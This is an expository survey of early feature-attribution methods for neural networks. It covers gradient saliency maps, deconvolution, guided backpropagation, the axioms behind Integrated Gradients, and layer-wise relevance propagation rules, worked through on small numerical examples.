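# Early neural-network explanation methods as heuristics, and the foundations of Integrated Gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition

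## Attributing a prediction to its inputs, and what can justify a method

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The inputs can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or a patient's laboratory values. Most of the work concerns deep neural networks, which became the most accurate tools for recognising images in the early 2010s. These networks have millions of parameters, and nobody could tell from them why a network had labelled a particular picture "fireboat". For an image, researchers usually draw the numbers as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raise the label's score and blue for pixels that lower it. A doctor could use a heatmap to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer could use one to catch a network relying on something irrelevant.

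Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the problem formally. A network is a function $F$ that turns $n$ numbers into one score. An attribution at the input $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$, is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. The difficulty is that this definition does not specify what "contribution" means. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use an even looser definition, under which any rule that takes a model and an input and returns one number per feature is an attribution method, including a rule that gives every feature the value 7.

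The definition fixes the form of an attribution but not which attribution is right, and in practice different methods give very different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper also distinguishes attribution from explanation and causal effect, which people often confuse with it. Explanation is broader and includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. A causal effect is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature from outside, and most attribution methods measure that only under further assumptions about how the data arose. Because the methods disagree, anyone who uses one needs a reason to prefer its attributions to the others.

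### ReLU networks, gradients and the backward pass

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes the outputs $a_j$ of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds the results together with a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In the networks that matter here this function is nearly always the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

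$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Without the ReLU, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The ReLU turns each neuron on or off for a given input, and which neurons are on changes from input to input.

The gradient of the output is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To compute the gradient, software first runs the network forwards on the input and records which neurons are on. It then makes a backward pass, starting at the output with the value 1 and working back layer by layer. Along the way it multiplies by the weights and by the slope of each ReLU, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli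 and colleagues, 2017) describes the same computation as a sum over paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it, so a path through a switched-off neuron contributes nothing.

One backward pass yields the derivatives for all inputs. The obvious alternative, blanking out a few inputs at a time and rerunning the network, can take hours for a single image. This difference in speed is a large part of why so many early explanation methods are slightly modified backward passes.

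A single neuron is enough to see the arithmetic, and it is small enough that one can work through every later method on it by hand:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad x = (2, 1)$$

The sum inside the ReLU is $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$. Because this is positive, the output is $h = 2$ and the ReLU's slope is 1, so the gradient is the pair of weights, $(2, -1)$. If the sum had been negative, the output and both derivatives would have been zero.

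### Why a linear model seems to explain itself

Practitioners explain the score of a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, by multiplying each weight by the value of its feature. Sundararajan and colleagues start from this practice when they describe their work in plain language in *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog. The products $w_i x_i$ add up to the score minus the intercept $b$, so they account for the inputs' entire contribution to the score.

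A feature's weight shows how sensitive the output is to that feature, but not how much the feature contributed to a given prediction. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The weights show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns about ten times as much. If the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from the first investment and 10,000 from the second (misprinted as 1,000 in the paper). The first investment therefore contributes more to this prediction, even though the output is more sensitive to the second.

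Even here, the products implicitly use a baseline of zero, which is reasonable for money or dark pixels but odd for body temperature. When features are correlated, the coefficients also no longer adequately show what each feature contributes, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so the natural way to carry the habit over to a network is to replace the weights with the gradient. The score of feature $i$ becomes $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, which is called gradient × input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) presented this as a simple way to improve gradient heatmaps, and also used a first-order Taylor approximation to interpret each score as the estimated effect of replacing that input with zero. The approximation treats the slope at $x$ as if it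 stayed the same all the way to zero.

For the example neuron, gradient × input gives $(2 \cdot 2,\ -1 \cdot 1) = (4, -1)$. These sum to 3, but the output is 2. The difference of $-1$ is the bias, which belongs to neither input. In a linear model this is harmless, because the intercept is a single known number that can be reported separately. A deep network has biases in every layer, and their effect on the output depends on which neurons are active, so the difference changes with the input.

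A near-zero gradient at the input is a bigger problem than the biases. A post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a photograph that Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Gradient × input, summed over all the pixels, came to 0.000046. The pixels highlighted in the heatmap, below a bridge, had no visible connection to a fireboat. Sundararajan and colleagues dimmed the picture in steps to black and recorded the score at each step. The score rose steeply with brightness while the picture was very dark, then stayed flat from about a fifth of full brightness upwards. The slope at the actual photograph was therefore close to zero and reflected almost none of the rise. Some flattening near certainty is unavoidable because a probability cannot exceed 1, but they report the same effect for other images, outputs and networks.

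Reading a network's weights directly does not explain how its inputs led to a prediction. The input layer's weights cover only the first step of the computation, and the later layers' weights apply to quantities that have no plain meaning for a person.

Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues fed a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. In a deep ReLU network, the number of places where the gradient jumps can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, and these jumps also appear in heatmaps made from the gradient.

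### What can count as a reason to believe an attribution

Since the linear recipe does not carry over to deep networks, every method for them needs a replacement, and its designers have to justify the one they choose.

People have often justified an explanation method by the fact that its heatmaps look right, for example because they highlight the dog and not the lawn. Ancona and colleagues object that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, and so penalise a method that reflects the network more closely when the network does something unexpected. If a heatmap highlights the lawn, it may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the network recognises dogs by their lawns, and we can't tell which by looking at it.

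Designers have also justified methods by a single desirable property, most often conservation, the requirement that the scores sum to the output. This requirement is sensible but does little to constrain the scores, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) show in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* with two absurd methods. One spreads the output evenly over all the pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both conserve the output, and when the output is positive, both also avoid negative scores, another property that Montavon and colleagues ask for.

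From here on, a method is "heuristic" if it is justified by how its pictures look, by one such property, or by both. A heuristic method can still be accurate.

A more ambitious way to defend a method is to list axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have, and prove which methods satisfy all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues took this route because they found no experiment that could distinguish artefacts of altered data from faults in the network or in the attribution method. A common experiment scrambles the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. But the output may fall simply because the scrambled picture is unlike anything the network saw in training. Theorems derived from axioms avoid this problem because they hold for any dataset, but someone still has to choose the axioms. Sarpong and Commey accept this, and say that when two methods disagree,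 asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that, for a smooth model with little curvature, a few of these axioms and a continuity condition are enough to force the scores close to gradient × input, with the input measured from the baseline.

One can also derive a method from a mathematical approximation, by expanding the function around a reference point, keeping the first-order terms, and reading each term as the contribution of one feature. The scores then have a definite meaning, and one can check how good the approximation is. Gradient × input is derived this way, but in the fireboat example the approximation is off by a factor of about twenty thousand, so the derivation does little to justify the scores. A derivation is useful only to the extent that its assumptions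 hold for the network being explained.

Tests with a known answer look like the most convincing evidence, but they are hard to find. Samek and colleagues consider it generally impossible to collect true explanations for deep networks, since an expert would first have to understand how the network decides. The known answers therefore come from artificial cases. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on DNA sequences 200 letters long, where positive sequences had to contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the example they show, gradient × input missed GATA entirely. This is good evidence, but it assumes that the network used the patterns the task required. Linear models are the other source of known answers, though *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) reports that several popular methods fail even on these.

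### The claim that the early methods were heuristic

The claim that early explanation methods were heuristics has two main sources. Montavon and colleagues made it about layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. They wrote that the rules for dividing the score obeyed conservation, but that the choice among all the possible rules was "mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification". They criticized deconvolution, an earlier method that alters the backward pass, more strongly, writing that its pixel values had no defined meaning beyond forming a pattern that a viewer could interpret.

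Two years later, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed two axioms they considered basic. Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. They found that most earlier methods break one or the other, including deconvolution, LRP, guided backpropagation (a close relative of deconvolution) and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

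Montavon and colleagues criticized how people had arrived at their rules, while Sundararajan and colleagues criticized the rules for failing a condition that even a carefully derived method can fail.

Both groups were also proposing a replacement, so neither was a neutral historian of the earlier methods. Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms that their own method, Integrated Gradients, satisfies. Montavon and colleagues' admission is easier to believe because it concerned their own earlier work. All five had been on the six-person team that wrote the original LRP paper, and they meant Deep Taylor Decomposition to supply the justification LRP had lacked. Lundberg and Lee, who also had a rival method, used the same word in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They called DeepLIFT's back-propagation rules intuitive but "heuristically chosen", and said much the same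 of the settings in LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model around it.

Integrated Gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition are not the only explanation methods with a theoretical foundation. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among cooperating players. A feature's score is a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature is added to each possible set of the other features. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only one additive attribution has three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. At least three earlier methods had already used Shapley values to explain predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues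 remarked that the researchers behind this line of work had not been studying deep networks.

Taylor expansions were not new either. Montavon and colleagues trace the idea to a method in econometrics, and the original LRP paper had already proposed a Taylor decomposition alongside its propagation rules. The part of attribution that lacked a foundation in 2015 was the set of rules for sending a score backwards through a deep network. The plain gradient is a partial exception among these rules because it has an exact meaning, whether or not it is a good explanation.

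## Gradient maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Researchers used gradients to explain predictions before deep networks became standard in image recognition. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) wanted a procedure that could explain individual predictions from any classifier. Feature selection, a common tool at the time, ranked features for a whole dataset, which doesn't show when a feature matters for only some inputs.

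Take a model that outputs the probability $p(x)$ that an input belongs to the positive class. Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of the prediction at $x_0$ as the gradient of that probability:

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}$$

The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether the probability rises or falls when that feature increases slightly, and the size shows how fast. This holds even when the model predicts badly. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, do not output a probability. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second, smoother classifier to the labels that the first one assigned, and took the gradient of the second. The gradient then describes the second classifier, not the original. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the two disagreed on 2% of the test images.

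Their most demanding test came from drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model rather than a neural network, to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for another 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures tend to cause mutations and that five others counteract them. Nine of the ten had mostly positive gradients, and the exception appeared in very few compounds. All five of the counteracting substructures had negative gradients. The gradients also matched a known exception for steroids. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but toxicologists reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. In nearly all the steroids that contained an epoxide, the epoxide's gradient was just below zero.

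This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because the chemistry came from outside the model. But like the test on DNA sequences, it assumes that the model had learned the right patterns.

Baehrens and colleagues also described a case where the gradient fails, using three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. The probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though the horizontal coordinate alone decides the class. Second derivatives can still show which coordinate matters there, but not in which direction. If the probability is completely flat around a point, as it nearly was for the fireboat photograph, derivatives can't show which inputs matter.

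### From gradients to pictures

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to a deep network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of a chosen class. They started from a linear model, where they took the magnitude of a weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the photograph by its first-order Taylor expansion and used the derivatives as the weights. Each pixel has three colour values, and they kept the largest derivative in absolute value:

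$$M_{ij} = \max_{c}\ \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here $S$ is the class score and $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. They called the result a saliency map, a name many later papers use for any heatmap. Because of the absolute value, the map does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The derivative is also not multiplied by the pixel's value, so the map measures sensitivity rather than contribution, as in the example of the two investments.

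Simonyan and colleagues interpreted the highlighted pixels as those that need to change least to affect the class score most. They added that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about how networks behave and does not follow from the Taylor expansion.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the guess in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. They took the pixels in the top 5% of the map as samples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the foreground. An image counted as correct if any of five attempts succeeded, and their entry was wrong on 46.4% of the test images. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations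 and they had not. Their entry the year before had used location data and had a higher error, 50.0%.

Large gradients therefore tend to fall on the labelled object, although the colour segmentation also helped locate it. The contest could not show whether the map identifies the pixels the network relied on, because those pixels may lie in the background, such as the lawn around the dog.

The maps were also speckled and hard to read. *SmoothGrad* (2017) tried to fix this by averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the same image.

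### Deconvolution

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network to see what the neurons in the middle of an image network respond to, so that they could improve the network without relying on trial and error. They were not particularly interested in explaining why a photograph received its label.

The networks they studied are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Pooling layers then shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. To examine one value in a feature map, Zeiler and Fergus set all the others in its layer to zero and send that value back towards the pixels, undoing one layer at a time:

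1. At a pooling layer, they put the value back at the position where the maximum had been. The forward pass records these positions, which they call switches.
2. At a ReLU, they apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so that negative values become zero.
3. At a convolution, they apply the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally.

They justify the second step by symmetry. Features in the forward network are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. This argument supports a way of reconstructing features, but it has no connection to how much a pixel changes the output.

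Zeiler and Fergus describe the finished picture as a small piece of the input image, with structures "weighted according to their contribution" to the feature. They do not define contribution or argue that the three steps compute it. The picture resembles the input because of the switches, which are specific to each image. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that, apart from the classifier output, the switches seem to be the only source of information about the image in the backward pass. In a network without pooling, deconvolution therefore shows average features that do not depend on the particular image.

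The method was useful to engineers. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest and saw regular artefacts in the second layer, which they traced to filters moving across the image in steps that were too large. They halved the step from four pixels to two and shrank the first filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. On validation images, the share of photographs whose true label was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. That the pictures helped them find the problem is evidence that the pictures carry information about the network, although it is not evidence about the score of any single pixel.

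Zeiler and Fergus also checked their pictures directly by sliding a grey square across three photographs and recording the activity of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer. The activity dropped when the square covered the region that appeared in the deconvolution picture, and they took this as validation of their other pictures. They also recorded the probability of the correct label, with mixed results. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature was the dog's face, and hiding the face also lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest feature responded to faces, but the classifier was sensitive to a dog. Anyone who read these pictures as explanations of the label would therefore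 have been misled in two of the three cases. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge this and explain that the classifier uses many feature maps.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) developed guided backpropagation while studying whether image networks need pooling layers. Their paper, *Striving for Simplicity*, showed that a network without them can do as well on several benchmarks. When they used deconvolution to see what such a network had learned, it produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, because without pooling there are no switches to tie the reconstruction to an image.

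They solved this by combining deconvolution with the ordinary gradient. A ReLU blocks the backward signal if the neuron was off in the forward pass, as in the gradient, or if the signal is negative, as in deconvolution. The pattern of active neurons then makes the visualisation depend on the input image, as the switches had done. They justified the second condition by saying that a negative signal belongs to a neuron that lowers the activation they want to visualise. They acknowledged that the result is an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one.

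Their only evidence for the method is pictures. They added pooling to the trained network so that deconvolution would have switches, and compared the three methods on its highest layers. Guided backpropagation gave sharp images with and without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Since the added pooling might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again looked cleaner. They call its reconstructions "significantly more accurate", but they judged accuracy only by how sharp and recognisable the images were. Judging by eye was normal at the time. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 survey, says a major limitation of such visualisations is that they are typically judged by the method's inventors.

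Springenberg and colleagues say that guided backpropagation shows the part of an image that most activates a neuron, but they attach no meaning to the number at a single pixel. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) interprets these numbers for a variant of the method, stating that a pixel stands out only if it has at least one path to the output along which every neuron is on and every derivative is positive. This condition is definite but weak, because a pixel can have such a path and still have no effect on the output.

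### Three rules for a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues had already noticed how close deconvolution is to the gradient. Both methods apply the flipped filters when going backwards through a convolution, and both send the signal to the position of the maximum when going backwards through a pooling layer. Deconvolution differs from the gradient only at the ReLU, as does guided backpropagation. Let $z$ be the neuron's input in the forward pass, $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above, and $T$ the signal that the ReLU sends on. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

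$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & T = R\cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]\\
\text{deconvolution:}\quad & T = R\cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0]\\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & T = R\cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R>0]
\end{aligned}
$$

The three methods are identical in a model without ReLUs, so Simonyan and colleagues' argument from linear models gives no reason to prefer one over another.

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is enough to separate them:

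$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad x = (1, 1)$$

The three neurons have forward inputs 2, 1 and −1, so the first two are on and the third is off. The output is $2 - 1 + 0 = 1$. The backward pass starts with the value 1 at the output and reaches the neurons as $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, which are their weights in $F$. Each neuron that passes its signal back multiplies it by its input weights.

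| Neuron | Forward input | Backward signal | Sent to $(x_1, x_2)$ if passed | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | 2 | +1 | (1, 1) | passes | passes | passes |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | 1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | passes | blocked | blocked |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$ | −1 | +1 | (1, −1) | blocked | passes | blocked |
| Total | | | | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

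With the first two neurons on and the third off, the function is $(x_1 + x_2) - x_1 = x_2$. For positive $x_2$, this holds whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $x_2 + 1$, a region that extends well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the point. Throughout that region $x_1$ has no effect on the output, so the gradient, $(0, 1)$, is correct.

Guided backpropagation gives both inputs the same score. It keeps the neuron through which $x_1$ raises the output and discards the one through which $x_1$ lowers it by the same amount. The condition in the photo-orientation paper holds for $x_1$, since a path with an active neuron and positive derivatives connects it to $F$, but changing $x_1$ does not change $F$.

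Deconvolution gives the whole score to the irrelevant input and zero to the relevant one. This happens because the third neuron's backward signal is positive, even though the neuron is off and contributes nothing to the output. Because this network has no pooling, deconvolution never uses the forward pass, so it would return $(2, 0)$ at every input if started from the value 1.

The example shows that the two modified rules can give wrong results even for a function as simple as $x_2$. It is arguably contrived, since its two active neurons cancel each other exactly, and it does not show how often the rules fail in a network trained on photographs or what they produce there instead.

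### Why the sharper methods show the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) took up that question in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They started from a difference that several groups had already observed. When the class being explained changes, the gradient map of the same photograph changes a great deal, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation images stay almost the same. An explanation of a network's score for "tabby cat" should not look identical to an explanation of its score for an unrelated class.

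Their theorems concern a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. All the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. This network is untrained, so an explanation of its output should contain nothing recognisable.

Consider one patch $y$ of the image, as large as a filter. Filter $i$ has weights $w_i$, and its neuron at this patch enters the chosen class score with weight $v_i$. Guided backpropagation sends back to the patch the sum

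$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, v_i)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y > 0\,]$$

With many filters, the sum divided by $N$ is close to its expected value. The factor $\max(0, v_i)$ is never negative, so its average is a positive number, $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The remaining factor keeps a filter only if its neuron was on, that is, if the filter points more towards the patch than away from it. The random filters point in all directions, but the average of the half that the ReLU keeps points exactly along the patch. Multiplying the two averages gives

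$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

So the method returns each patch as a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping patches together reproduce the photograph. The result does not depend on the class. To obtain the whole image, Nie and colleagues also assume that all patches have about the same norm $\lVert y\rVert$ and ignore the borders. If the norms differ, faint patches come out too strong relative to the others.

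Both conditions in the rule are necessary to recover the image. The gradient uses $v_i$ in place of $\max(0, v_i)$, and because $v_i is as often negative as positive, the terms cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution keeps $\max(0, v_i)$ but drops the condition on the forward pass, so it averages over all the filters, which also cancel. With a pooling layer, deconvolution begins to recover the image as well. The largest value in a block nearly always belongs to a neuron that was on, so the switches select roughly the same neurons as the forward condition would. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfect selection causes the texture-like patterns in deconvolution pictures.

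Small filters also matter, because the average converges faster when each filter has fewer weights. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, on the order of a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes the whole image as input, would need far more neurons.

The experiments on random networks agree with the theory. In a convolutional network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. When Nie and colleagues added pooling, deconvolution did too. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons, all three methods produced noise. Even 70,000 hidden neurons, tested on a smaller version of the photograph, did not match the results from a convolutional network with 64 filters. In a randomly weighted VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image classifier, deconvolution and guided backpropagation both reproduced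 every fine detail of the photograph.

Nie and colleagues offer an argument, not a theorem, for trained networks, which are harder to analyse because their weights are not random. Trained filters respond to certain patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns drop out and the image is only partly recovered. To explain why the class still makes no difference, they show that the weights into two neurons of the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have very similar histograms, and infer that sending a signal back from any neuron in that layer gives nearly the same picture. This inference is weak, because two neurons can have the same histogram of weights with those weights attached to quite different inputs.

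For trained networks the experiments therefore have to do most of the work:

- For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two random classes and measured the distance between the two resulting pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, in both trained and random networks.
- They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, and the other two pictures hardly changed.
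- They kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and gave the final, fully connected layers random weights. The guided backpropagation picture looked almost the same as in the fully trained network.

The last experiment is the most damaging because the picture hardly depends on the fully connected layers, where the network combines its features into a decision. The first experiment supports the gradient less than it may seem to, because the gradient map in the random networks is noise, and noise also differs between classes. A map must change with the class to explain the choice between classes, but that change alone does not show that the map is an explanation.

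*When Explanations Lie* (2019) also lists both modified methods among those that fail the randomisation test of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which checks whether a method's heatmap changes when random weights replace the trained ones. But the pictures do depend partly on what a network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted that object. This fits Nie and colleagues' account of trained networks, in which training determines which patches survive. They saw the same effect when they compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector. The pictures looked alike, but guided backpropagation also removed parts of the background. A guided backpropagation picture can therefore show what kind of pattern a network has learned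 to keep and still be useless for finding out why it chose one label over another.

### Use after the criticism

Researchers continued to use these methods after the criticism. The photo-orientation paper applied guided backpropagation five years after Nie and colleagues published their analysis, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) aimed to improve the removal of noise from gradient maps. There is less evidence of use in 2025 and 2026. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that a heatmap can look coherent, like the output of an edge detector, yet be unrelated to the model's decision. It runs a randomisation test on its own heatmaps for that reason. The warning appears to be still current, but this doesn't show how many people still use the three methods.

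## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted pixel scores that sum to the network's output, so that each score is a share of the prediction. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produce values that do not sum to the output or to any other definite quantity. Bach and colleagues treated a positive score as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. They measured the prediction from zero because they had in mind classifiers whose output is positive if the object is present and negative if it is absent, so zero is the point of greatest uncertainty.

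Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output one layer at a time:

1. Run the network forwards on the image and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its value, $f(x)$.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it.
4. Add up the shares that each lower neuron receives. The total is its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels.

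If the shares always sum to the relevance of the neuron they came from, every layer has the same total relevance, and the pixel scores satisfy conservation.

The scores depend on how one divides the relevance in step 3. The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each input added to the sum inside the neuron. With $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ for that sum, neuron $k$ passes to neuron $j$ the share

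$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

In the example neuron from the first section, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at $x = (2, 1)$, the inputs contribute 4 and −1 and the bias contributes −1, for a sum of 2. The relevance to divide is the output, also 2, so the inputs receive $(4, -1)$ and the bias receives −1. Bach and colleagues allow the user to redistribute the bias's share to the inputs. Splitting it equally here would give $(3.5, -1.5)$, which sums to 2.

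### Conservation leaves the scores open

Conservation gives one equation per neuron. If a neuron has 100 inputs, its relevance is split into 100 shares, and the equation leaves 99 of them free.

Bach and colleagues acknowledge that a decomposition that conserves the output is "neither unique" nor guaranteed to be meaningful. In their counterexample for a linear classifier, each input's share is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. On the example neuron this gives $(1.6, 0.4)$. The scores sum to the output of 2, but $x_2$ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. The two absurd methods of Montavon and colleagues also conserve the output. Spreading it evenly gives $(1, 1)$, and assigning it all to the first input gives $(2, 0)$. The basic rule's scores, however, sum to 3 rather than 2, because the bias absorbs −1.

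Bach and colleagues suggest further constraints. For example, among the inputs that increase a neuron's sum, one with a larger contribution should never get a smaller share. This usually rules out giving everything to the first pixel but still allows an even split.

### The ε-rule and the αβ-rule

The basic rule divides by $z_k$, which is close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, the inputs receive 500 and −499. To keep the shares bounded, Bach and colleagues added a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ that moves the denominator away from zero:

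$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the inputs in this case receive about 4.95 and −4.94. But the shares now sum to only 0.01, so nearly all of the neuron's relevance is lost.

The αβ-rule avoids the cancellation without a constant of this kind. It divides the relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately:

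$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{i}(a_i w_{ik})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{i}(a_i w_{ik})^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts + and − keep only the positive or only the negative part of a number. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) write the rule this way in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta = -1$ is $\beta = 1$ here. They also included the bias in the sums. If the sums exclude the bias and the neuron has contributions of both signs, the rule conserves relevance exactly.

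The two parameters also let the user set the weight of negative evidence. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with positive relevance passes down one unit of negative relevance for every two of positive relevance, but with α = 1 and β = 0 it passes down no negative relevance.

On the example neuron, the rules give:

| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 4 | −1 | 3 |
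| ε-rule, ε = 0.01 | 3.98 | −0.995 | 2.985 |
| ε-rule, ε = 100 | 0.078 | −0.020 | 0.059 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1, without the bias | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1, with the bias | 4 | −1 | 3 |

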